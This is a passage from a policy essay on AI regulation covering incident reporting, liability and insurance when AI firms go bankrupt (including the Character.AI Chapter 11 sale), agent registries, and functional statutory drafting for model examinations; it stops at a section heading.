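On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

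The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting safety incidents in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add the reports to a public database and alert people who can fix urgent hazards. A monthly bulletin, *Callback*, retells instructive cases. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for it, even if the FAA learns of it another way.

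The system has run for half a century and received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. That is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. The number of accidents the reports prevented is harder to determine, because cockpit alarms and better training also helped make flying much safer over the same period. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs.

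For AI, the arrangement would have to change in several ways:

- A pilot has a licence to lose and is on board if the aircraft crashes. An AI engineer usually has neither reason to report, and risks losing a job. California's law protects whistleblowers in a specific category, employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem while doing other work would have to rely on more general laws.
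- Removing names hides a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others. With only a handful of frontier developers, readers could often guess which one a report was about.
- Immunity for a person who made an honest mistake is easier to defend than immunity for a company that saved money on safety. It should not extend to deliberate violations, and it should leave victims free to seek compensation.

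NASA's system also operates alongside compulsory reporting. Airlines must immediately report accidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. A drafter who copied only NASA's confidential system would learn about many small errors but might miss the disasters. A sensible system for AI would combine a legal duty to report serious harm with a voluntary, confidential channel for near misses, run by someone other than the enforcer.

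Current AI laws only partly separate learning from punishment. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General brings cases, but either may pass reports to other agencies. The New York office that receives reports must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but its AI Office both receives reports and enforces the rules. act legal leaves open whether that assurance will hold in practice.

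### How to tell that reporting is failing

A short list of incidents may mean that little went wrong or that incidents went unreported. California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 2028. Because the definitions are so narrow, an empty summary would reveal little about safety. The recipient should compare its list with news stories, whistleblowers' accounts and outside databases. If those sources include serious incidents that no company reported, either the definition or its enforcement is at fault. A list with many injuries and no near misses is also suspicious, since near misses should be more common.

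The ambulance accident could produce four reports from two companies, and someone totaling them might count four accidents. A shared reference number would prevent this. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of their own. New York would then still get a copy of each report, but California's law does not require one.

Attempts to avoid duplicate reports can leave gaps. In draft guidance, the European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring reports on AI that runs power or water networks only when it breaches fundamental rights, because other EU laws already cover outages. Outage reports under those laws go to infrastructure or cybersecurity authorities, which may have no reason to ask which model was responsible. Elsewhere, the draft treats an irreversible outage caused by AI as a serious incident under the Act, so a provider could reasonably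 be unsure whether to report it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

The EU's seven-day deadline for authorities is the best safeguard in the current laws against reports going unread. California's office must review developers' reports, but the law sets no deadline for the review and requires no action afterwards. The office need not review reports from the public, which would include any report the operator chose to send. A useful yearly summary would include how many reports led to a warning, a repair or a reasoned decision to do nothing. It would also identify any fault found at several developers. Schwab and colleagues found that no body was responsible for noticing such patterns.

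Some definitions of a reportable incident fit one type of product better than others. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers AI systems but not models, so the Commission has to rely on the code and separate guidelines to apply it to models. The draft guidance also judges a malfunction partly against the performance stated in a system's technical documentation, which works for a scanner that reads X-rays but less well for an agent that can attempt almost anything. Under the American laws, the ambulance agent would not be covered if its model had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of more than 10^26, though the patients' injuries would be the same. Before adopting a definition, a drafter can test it on the same injury caused by a chatbot, an agent, a small specialised model and two models working together. If the duty to report applies in only some of these cases, the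 definition depends on the product.

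## Paying for harm when the responsible firm may be gone

Promptly reporting the fault in the Lyon ambulance agent might stop it from recurring, but the two injured patients would still need someone to pay for their care. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, compensates the injured and gives firms a reason to try to prevent harm.

Liability is meant to compensate victims and encourage care, and it can do either without the other. Suppose a company is fully insured and pays the same premium however it behaves. Insurance compensates its victims in full, but the company saves nothing by being careful. Now suppose an uninsured company takes every sensible precaution because liability could ruin it. If it has an accident anyway and goes bankrupt, its victims get little.

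Small companies also have less reason to take care than the law intends, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $32 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth up to $2 million a year to society. But the owners can lose only $32 million, so the safeguard is worth only $320,000 a year to them. If it costs $1 million a year, a company that cares only about profit won't buy it.

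### Negligence and defective products

Most claims over AI injuries rest on one of two legal theories. In negligence, the victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In strict product liability, even a careful company can still be liable if the victim shows that its product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot for six months with the best available methods, and it still encourages a user to hurt himself. A negligence claim might fail because the testing was reasonable, but a product liability claim could succeed if a court found the chatbot less safe than people are entitled to expect. The two claims often differ less in the United States, where many courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm.

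Strict liability suits AI in one respect, because victims rarely know what happened inside the developer and so would struggle to prove negligence. But it is harder on a careful company that had no way of finding the defect. Under either standard, victims can collect only what the defendant is able to pay.

### Whom a European victim can sue

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive gives an injured person a long list of possible defendants:

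- the company that develops a product, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use;
- the maker of a defective component, which can include an AI model inside a larger system;
- a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control;
- for a maker outside the EU, the importer or the maker's authorised representative, or if there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the product;
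- a distributor that fails to name one of these within a month of being asked, and in some cases an online marketplace.

This comes close to functional regulation because it identifies people by their part in supplying the product. In the Lyon case, the operator built the agent for its own use and the developer supplied a component. If defects in both the agent and the component caused the injuries, the patients could claim the full amount from either the operator or the developer.

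The directive does not cover an open-weight model if its maker supplies it free and outside any commercial activity. A company that builds the model into a commercial product is still liable for the product.

Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Incident reports could be useful evidence. But claimants cannot point to a breach of the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties until those duties apply.

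The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Each member state has to write the rules into national law, and until it does, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. In a country that is late, a victim might have to use the old rules or sue the government for the delay.

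If every liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist, the directive allows member states to pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one that does not use public money. European law thus recognises the function of compensating these victims but does not require anyone to perform it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts would in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. This would have mattered most where the product rules do not apply, as when a hiring system rejects someone unlawfully. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. These claims now depend on each country's law.

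### American cases and bills

In the United States, courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also kept Google in the case as a possible component supplier.

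The case never reached a jury. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family. A settlement compensates the family that signs it, but it gives later families no ruling on whether the app was defective.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, claiming negligence and defective design. Their legal theories are similar to Garcia's, but OpenAI has far more money to pay a judgment.

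Legislators have moved in different directions:

- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.
- The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. It would also require foreign developers to name someone in the United States who can receive legal papers.
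- The RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about them.

The RISE Act shows why it helps to separate compensating victims from giving firms a reason to prevent harm. Doctors would remain liable and usually carry malpractice insurance, so many patients would still get paid. But the developer, which is best placed to fix the model, would have less reason to do so.

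### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers in 2021, lets users create AI characters and talk to them. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the service. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

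On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its debts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs alone would probably have been enough to bankrupt it. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, and eight months at that peak would have brought in $42.4 million, less than it spent on computing. The money available to victims therefore depended heavily on a business model that had little to do with their injuries.

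Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Under this common bankruptcy arrangement, the buyer gets the business, and people with claims against the old company seek payment from the sale money rather than from the buyer.

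The two main bidders were Disney, which offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million for the app, the models, the brand and the users' accounts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. The order also had to let users' chats pass to the buyer without further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy, age checks and minors expired when the sale closed.

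State attorneys general had been objecting since October. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data, but the template contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The court had already indicated that it would overrule objections to the bidding rules from many of the states and the government's bankruptcy watchdog. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that they put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, with over 2.1 million registered to minors. The data included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

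Jones (2026) went further in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* and asked the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether the company had collected the data lawfully.

Smirks and Pangs won the 1 December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Character.ai said that the buyer would not receive the accounts and data of under-18s, and that existing adult users would keep their chat histories. Both sales still needed the court's approval, and the judge scheduled a hearing for 7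 and 8 December.

Less is known about the people with injury claims. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and injured people without a settlement or insurance are usually paid alongside other unsecured creditors, after secured lenders and the costs of the case. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the lawsuits would be treated, and no creditors' committee existed yet. Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026) records that a minor's guardian filed a statement on 29 October and that the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. Dropping the clause protects people who missed a deadline, but it doesn't increase the money available to pay claims.

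The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the debts the company reported. The states' conditions might have lowered the price, since the chats are part of what a buyer pays for. An injured former user could therefore have wanted a high price as a creditor but strict limits on the data as a customer. Claimants may also need the chats as evidence, so a court should make sure someone preserves the records that don't pass to the buyer.

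### Sixteen cents on the dollar

Suppose a company's AI system injures people, and courts award them $200 million. The company has no insurance, and a buyer pays $32 million for everything it owns, free and clear. If all of that money went to the victims, they would receive 16 cents on the dollar.

They would probably get less. Say the bankruptcy costs $4 million, a secured lender takes $8 million, and landlords and suppliers are owed $50 million. That leaves $20 million for $250 million of claims, or 8 cents on the dollar.

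Now suppose the law had required the company to carry $100 million of liability insurance. The victims could then recover at most $132 million of their $200 million in claims, or 66 cents on the dollar. With the same costs and other creditors, the insurer pays the victims $100 million, and the $20 million is divided in proportion between their remaining $100 million of claims and the suppliers' $50 million. The victims get another $13.3 million, bringing their recovery to about 57 cents on the dollar.

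These percentages also measure the company's incentive to take care. With a 1% yearly risk, an uninsured company would pay up to $320,000 a year for a safeguard that removed the risk, which is 16% of the safeguard's $2 million value. If the company is insured and the safeguard lowers its premium by the full $1 million of expected claims, the safeguard is worth $1.32 million to the company, or 66% of its full value. If the premium stays the same, victims can still recover up to 66 cents on the dollar, but the company's incentive remains at 16%.

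### Four ways to keep the money available

Insurance is one of several ways to keep compensation available after the firm is gone. The table shows four of them applied to the invented case, ignoring bankruptcy costs and other creditors.

| Method | Who pays | Most that victims recover per dollar | Effect on care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The company's remaining assets | 16 cents | Weak |
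| $100 million of compulsory insurance | An insurer, then the company's assets | 66 cents | Good if premiums follow risk |
| Guarantee fund covering 80% of each award | Other companies in the industry | 80 cents | Weak if everyone pays the same levy |
| Successor liability | Whoever buys the business | Anything from almost nothing to a dollar | Depends on when the sale happens |
| Parent liability | The company that controls the firm | A dollar with a rich parent, 16 cents with none | Strong in a large group |

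In the invented case, a guarantee fund would owe $160 million and recover $32 million from the company's assets. If 20 other companies shared the remaining $128 million equally, each would pay $6.4 million for an accident it had nothing to do with. Careful companies would object, and with some reason. A fund works better as a second layer behind insurance, as in American nuclear power. Each plant's owner must buy about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

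**Successor liability** makes the buyer of a business liable for the seller's past harms. Outside bankruptcy, American law applies it to buyers of a company's assets only in limited cases, such as when the new company is really a continuation of the old one. A bankruptcy court can usually remove even that liability by approving a sale "free and clear" of it. General Motors sold its business to a new company this way in 2009, but in 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some claims over faulty ignition switches to proceed against the new company because the cars' owners had not received proper notice of the sale. Someone who discovers an AI injury only after a sale might make a similar argument, though the ruling does not bind the courts in Delaware.

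In an insolvency, successor liability may not raise any money. Nobody would pay $32 million for a business that came with $200 million of claims, so the sale might collapse. The buyer could also be a shell. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was formed in November 2026 and belongs to a venture fund. Claims against such a company might reach only the business it had just bought.

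Successor liability is more useful when a healthy company sells its business before anyone sues. Suppose the owners sell for $500 million, pay themselves the money and dissolve the company, and $200 million of claims arrive a year later. A buyer that expected to be liable for those claims would have paid less or held back some of the money, so the owners would have had a reason to prevent the harm.

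**Parent liability** is the simplest method where a rich parent company exists. American courts rarely make a parent pay for harm its subsidiary caused, so a statute would have to require it. A drafter could borrow the affiliate rule from the state AI laws, which already combine the revenue of companies in a group. Large groups might respond by leaving dangerous work to independent start-ups and buying the results. Character.AI illustrates the method's limits, because the families who sued Google had to argue that it had helped build or supply the technology, not that it owned the company.

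Insurance is the best base of the four, because the money exists before the accident and does not depend on who owns the firm afterwards. A functional rule could require a company to prove that a stated sum will be available to people it injures, for a stated number of years, even if it becomes insolvent or sells its business, and let it choose between an insurance policy, a bond and a parent company's guarantee. The number of years matters because many policies cover only claims made while they are in force. Under the European directive a victim can generally sue for up to ten years after a product goes on sale, and up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

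Deciding which firms should have this duty is harder. At its peak monthly revenue, Character.AI would have earned about $64 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. It had also switched from building its own models to adapting open-weight ones. An insurance rule that used the state laws' test for large developers would not have covered the company. It would be better to base the duty on how many people use a service and how vulnerable they are.

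### Price, insurability and moral hazard

The cost of insurance is hardest on small companies. If the chance of a full $100 million claim is 1% a year, the expected payout is $1 million, and with the insurer's costs and profit the premium might be $1.5 million. Character.AI was spending about $7 million a month on computing, so the premium would have been less than a week of that spending. The same premium could put a start-up with ten employees out of business. Scaling the required sum to the number of users would help, but it would leave less money for the victims of a small company that does great damage.

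A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether 1% is right. If the chance could be anything from 0.1% to 5%, the expected payout is between $100,000 and $5 million. Insurers respond to such uncertainty by charging for the worst case or refusing to sell. In January 2026 the American insurance industry's main supplier of standard policy wording introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company's ordinary policy may therefore not cover harm caused by its chatbot.

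AI losses can also happen at the same time. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be. If a thousand businesses run agents on the same model and an update introduces a fault, all of them could claim in the same week. Insurers can limit their exposure to any one model, and governments can cover losses above a certain level, as some do for terrorism. Neither measure helps with a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. For that risk, society has to rely on verification and the power to stop a dangerous system.

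The moral hazard objection is that people take less care when someone else pays. Insurers have long dealt with this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, raising premiums after claims and inspecting businesses before covering them. These methods depend on telling careful AI companies from careless ones, and insurers still have little evidence for making that distinction. Regular reports from independent examiners would give them a basis for setting prices. Until then, compulsory insurance would do more to compensate people for harm than to make companies careful, and drafters should not relax other safety duties on the assumption that insurers will enforce them.

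### When several companies share the fault

AI agents make it harder to say who caused a harm. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, a third supplies a tool it uses, and a fourth gives it instructions. Each may have behaved reasonably given what it knew. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, and argue that the AI Act's reliance on providers to disclose information does not solve it. Agents also widen the gaps in knowledge between these companies.

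When a responsible firm is bankrupt, the rule for dividing damages can greatly affect how much victims recover. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of harm, and a court finds the operator 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The operator is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victims get $4 million from the developer and little else. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the whole amount, so the developer pays $10 million and can try to recover $6 million from the operator's remaining assets.

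Joint and several liability does more to compensate victims, but it can distort incentives. The developer pays for mistakes it may have been unable to prevent, and an operator with no assets loses nothing extra. It would also help by giving the developer a reason to check its customers, and the developer might refuse to supply an operator without insurance. Developers of open-weight models cannot screen operators this way.

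### Registering models and agents

All of this assumes that victims can find a defendant. An AI agent that orders goods or signs contracts for days without supervision may leave no obvious trace of the person behind it. Hadfield points out that the law solved a similar problem for companies. A business that registers in an American state has to name an agent and an address for legal papers, so claimants don't have to track down its shareholders.

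Hadfield proposes the same for AI agents. Each would have a public, lasting identity, and if the law made users or developers responsible, the register would connect each agent to the responsible person or company. As with the model registry, anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, so revoking a dangerous agent's registration would cut it off from business. Private registers could help people who have contracts with one another, but people without a contract, such as the patients in Lyon, would need a public one.

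Hadfield's confidential model registry would help a court by recording who developed each advanced model, but a claimant would need a court order or a public extract to use it. Foreign developers that want American customers would also have a reason to register.

In the Lyon case, a register of agents would identify the operator, and a linked model entry would identify the developer. Neither entry would show who was at fault, but the patients would not have to work out which companies were involved before suing any of them.

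Registering the company responsible for an agent is little use to people the agent harms if the company has no money to pay them. Hadfield notes that if agents could one day own property and be sued themselves, they would need assets or insurance to satisfy claims. It makes sense to require the same now of the companies behind them. Many countries already require proof of insurance before they register a car, and a government could do the same for agents above a certain scale. If the operator later sold its business, the register could keep the old policy on record and add the new owner.

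People who wanted to avoid responsibility would not register. Banks, shops and hosts could refuse to deal with their agents, but an agent that sends threats or breaks into computers does not need anyone's agreement. A guarantee fund may be the only source of compensation for the victims of such agents, as it may be for people hit by uninsured drivers.

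## Assigning functions to bodies that may change

Every function on the list, including a guarantee fund or a register of agents, needs someone to run it. If a statute calls for examinations of dangerous models but names no examiner, nobody has to do the work. Drafters still have to name an institution, but they can word the statute so that the duty continues if the institution disappears.

The named body also needs powers, money and records. An examiner needs the developer's permission to test a model unless it can demand access, and it needs its predecessor's results to tell whether the model has become more dangerous since the last test. ARI would give government examiners dedicated funding and their own hiring authority, and suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. Developers would pay for private examinations through a fund that the regulator runs, so no examiner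 would collect fees directly from the company it examines.

### Six drafting steps

The following steps are an adaptation, not a published method, though the last two stay close to ARI's plan.

1. State the result that someone has to achieve, without mentioning an office or a technique.
2. Name the first body to do the job, and give it the powers, money and records it needs.
3. Name a successor and say when it takes over.
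4. Transfer records, unfinished work and pending deadlines to the successor.
5. Let a named authority update proxies, such as a compute figure, within limits set by the statute.
6. Set a date for the legislature to review the arrangement or let it expire.

Steps 3 and 4 have good precedents. In 2010 Congress passed a law abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings and loans (thrifts). The law divided the office's work among three other agencies, kept its orders in force, let pending lawsuits continue, and still required thrifts to file any reports they owed.

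Congress wrote that handover when it decided to close the office. An AI statute has to provide for one in advance, because an office can also stop working without a vote to close it. A new name is easy to handle, since the law can say that any reference to the old name means the new one. It is harder to deal with an office that still legally exists but no longer does its work, as might happen to the twice-renamed American testing office. A drafter can have the handover take effect after a period of inactivity, for example if the office completes no examinations for six months.

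For step 5, ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The regulator could add new areas of risk but not remove the five in the statute.

An analogy from Merton and Bodie helps with step 6. They imagine a high-speed train on track that can't handle its speed. A permanent low speed limit would protect the track, but nobody would ever benefit from the faster train, so they prefer to upgrade the track and limit the speed only in the meantime. A restriction on a new kind of AI system could similarly expire once examiners have a reliable test for it. The statute would have to specify who decides that the test is reliable, or the temporary limit could become permanent.

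### What paper was for

Commercial lawyers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Many statutes required a document to be "written", "signed" or "original", and these requirements were designed for paper. In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on electronic commerce, which countries can copy into their own legislation. The guide that UNCITRAL (1999) published with it describes a "functional equivalent approach". The drafters identified the purpose of each paper requirement and accepted electronic methods that served that purpose.

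They had considered stretching the definition of "writing" to cover computers, much as some older texts had stretched it to cover other technologies. The UN's 1980 convention on the sale of goods, for example, counts telegrams and telexes as writing, and hardly anyone uses either today.

The drafters listed eleven reasons why laws ask for writing. Among other things, a written document provides evidence that people meant to bind themselves, makes them aware of the consequences, lets each side keep a copy and helps tax auditors. The model law requires only that the information be "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". An email that both sides can reopen meets this test, unlike a message that vanishes after one reading.

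They left out permanence, because a note in pencil can count as writing even though anyone could rub it out. They also left out proof of who wrote the document, which a signature provides. If an electronic message had to serve all eleven functions, it would have to meet a stricter legal standard than paper does.

For signatures, the drafters picked the functions of identifying a person and showing that the person approves of the contents. A signing method has to do both and be as reliable as is appropriate for the purpose. The guide warns that detailed technical standards might tie the law to the technology of the day, so it instead lists 14 factors for judging reliability, including the size of the transaction, the customs of the trade and, last, "any other relevant factor". UNCITRAL later called the article on signatures the most widely used set of legislative criteria for treating electronic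 and handwritten signatures as equivalent.

The flexible standard also caused uncertainty. An owner's name typed at the end of an email is probably reliable enough when a shop orders $500 of paper, but it may not be when a refinery orders $5 million of crude oil, and neither side can be sure until a court decides. If the oil price then falls, the refinery could try to escape the contract by arguing that its own signature was unreliable, even though nobody doubts who sent the email.

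Later UN texts reduced this problem. They accept a method that has in fact identified the person and shown the person's intention, even if it might look unreliable in general. A 2022 model law also lets governments designate reliable services in advance. Courts presume that a designated service is reliable, but either side can bring evidence that it isn't.

### How the 1996 wording aged

In a note on merging its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) went through the old provisions and proposed what to do with each:

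| 1996 rule | Proposal or finding in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Writing | Keep the wording |
| Original documents | Use a slightly revised version from 2005, and perhaps shorten it |
| Signatures | Use the 2005 version, which asks for the person's "intention" instead of "approval" |
| Time and place of sending and receipt | Use the 2005 version, written with the internet in mind |
| Who counts as the sender of a message | Keep part of it; countries have not widely enacted some of the rest |
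| Acknowledgement of receipt | Perhaps drop it, because business needs have changed |
| Shipping documents | A 2017 model law may replace it |

The rule on writing states a result, and after thirty years UNCITRAL sees no need to change it. The rules on receipt and acknowledgement describe procedures suited to the systems of the 1990s, in which companies' computers exchanged orders in a standard format, and these rules have aged much more.

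The signature rule also states a result, yet it needed several revisions. The word "approval" was too narrow, because a witness who signs a will does not approve of what it says. The other changes mostly dealt with uncertainty about reliability. The rule needed revising because its drafters had not described the function quite correctly, not because new technology had made it obsolete.

A paper bill of lading, a shipping document, lets its holder claim the cargo, so only one person should hold it at a time. To reproduce this electronically, the 1996 rule required a message to be unique, which is difficult because computers can copy messages perfectly. Its drafters had mistaken uniqueness, the means by which paper limited control to one person, for part of the function. The 2017 text instead requires a method that gives one person exclusive control of the record.

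UNCITRAL says neutral rules are meant to accommodate future developments "without further legislative work", but it has produced five more texts on electronic commerce since 1996. Functional wording reduced the need for amendments but didn't end it, and UNCITRAL had already said in its 1999 guide that it might modify the law.

This is encouraging for AI rules only up to a point. Countries have adopted the UN texts unevenly, so good wording does not guarantee adoption. The model law also mostly grants permissions, and a company unsure about an electronic signature can still sign on paper. A developer unsure about a duty to test its model may have no such alternative and could face a fine. Finally, lawyers had centuries of experience with signatures before they tried to say what signatures were for, which is far more than anyone has with testing AI.

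### One regulator or several

Merton and Bodie use travel from England to France to illustrate their worry about relying on a single regulator. If people can cross the Channel only by plane, fog stops all travel, however many airlines there are. A single regulator can also stop all travel by grounding the planes because it wrongly expects bad weather. A tunnel with its own regulator gives travellers a second way across and a hovercraft gives them a third, and the three are unlikely to all fail at once.

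They accept the extra work for regulators because they think users' needs should come first. They also warn that a bad policy does more damage when regulators coordinate on it, because everyone follows it.

The analogy works best for functions where one success is enough. Suppose each of three examiners has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model. If their chances are independent, at least one of them finds it 93.6% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Letting any examiner block a release would therefore catch more dangerous models but also delay more safe ones.

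Independence is also hard to achieve, because three federal agencies under the same president may all stop testing in the same month. A federal agency, a state agency and a private examiner are less likely to fail together. ARI's plan keeps some of this variety by leaving states free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Compliance with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

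Other functions suit a single body better. If two regulators set different pass marks for the same test, developers would be unsure which to follow. In an emergency, two agencies could each wait for the other to act. ARI leaves open whether one authority or several should perform its three functions, but in either case wants the statute to grant the power to impose penalties. A reasonable division would have several examiners, a single authority that sets the federal minimum, and a single official, with a named deputy, who has to decide on emergency orders.

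### Two clauses for one duty

The two clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any law. Both deal with the earlier example of finding out whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The first names today's arrangements:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, its developer must submit it to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which shall test whether it gives dangerous help with biological weapons.

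The second follows the drafting steps:

> Anyone who develops or takes control of a highly capable AI model must have an independent examiner determine whether it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The examination must happen before the model does sustained work or leaves that person's control, and again after any change likely to alter the result. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is the examiner. It has access to any such model and is funded by a levy on developers. If it ceases to exist or completes no examinations for six months, the Department of Energy takes over its role, records, funds and unfinished examinations. A model is highly capable if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Secretary of Commerce may add other criteria each year, but only Congress may remove one. This clause's choice of examiner and criteria expires after five years unless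 Congress renews it.

The second clause is more than three times as long, which is a disadvantage. The table compares how well each clause would work after six changes.

| Change | Clause naming today's arrangements | Functional clause | Where the functional clause is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another company absorbs the developer | Holds | Holds | Parent and subsidiary may dispute who has control |
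| The developer goes bankrupt | May miss a buyer that releases a model it did not develop | Holds | A second examination leaves less money for creditors |
| The government abolishes the regulator | Fails | Holds | Trade secrets pass to an agency the developer did not choose |
| The developer publishes the weights | Covers the original, but may miss modified versions | Covers both on paper | Everyone who downloads a copy may need an examination |
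| The developer updates the model continuously | Unclear after the first release | Holds if the developer judges changes honestly | Nobody knows in advance which changes count |
| AI does most of the developer's research | Fails until release | Holds for biological weapons | "Sustained work" has no clear starting point |

### A developer that changed hands and names

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is a real example of the first change. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as having become a SpaceX subsidiary. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported a change of name in July. Another followed in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, Musk announced the third name after President Trump ordered a switch from "artificial intelligence"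 to "super intelligence", but set no date for it.

Both clauses still apply despite this. A subsidiary remains the developer of its models, and if it merges fully into its parent, company law normally passes its duties to the parent. This supports the view that large firms are stable targets for regulation. Naming xAI in a law would have caused some confusion that referring to "the developer" would avoid.

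The merger matters more for a trigger based on revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI's revenue as scant compared with SpaceX's. The state laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold after the merger. It may also have counted before, if Musk legally controlled both companies. Without the affiliate provision, a corporate deal could move a developer into or out of coverage without any change to its models.

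Both clauses are harder to apply to a partnership. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 8 July that SpaceXAI and the coding start-up Cursor were about to launch a model they had developed together. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor only in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), so if the model launched on schedule, it had two separate developers for about five weeks. The first clause refers to "its developer", which implies there is only one. The functional clause covers both companies, but each might assume that the other had arranged the examination. A drafter could make both responsible until one of them files the result.

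### Where the functional clause needs repair

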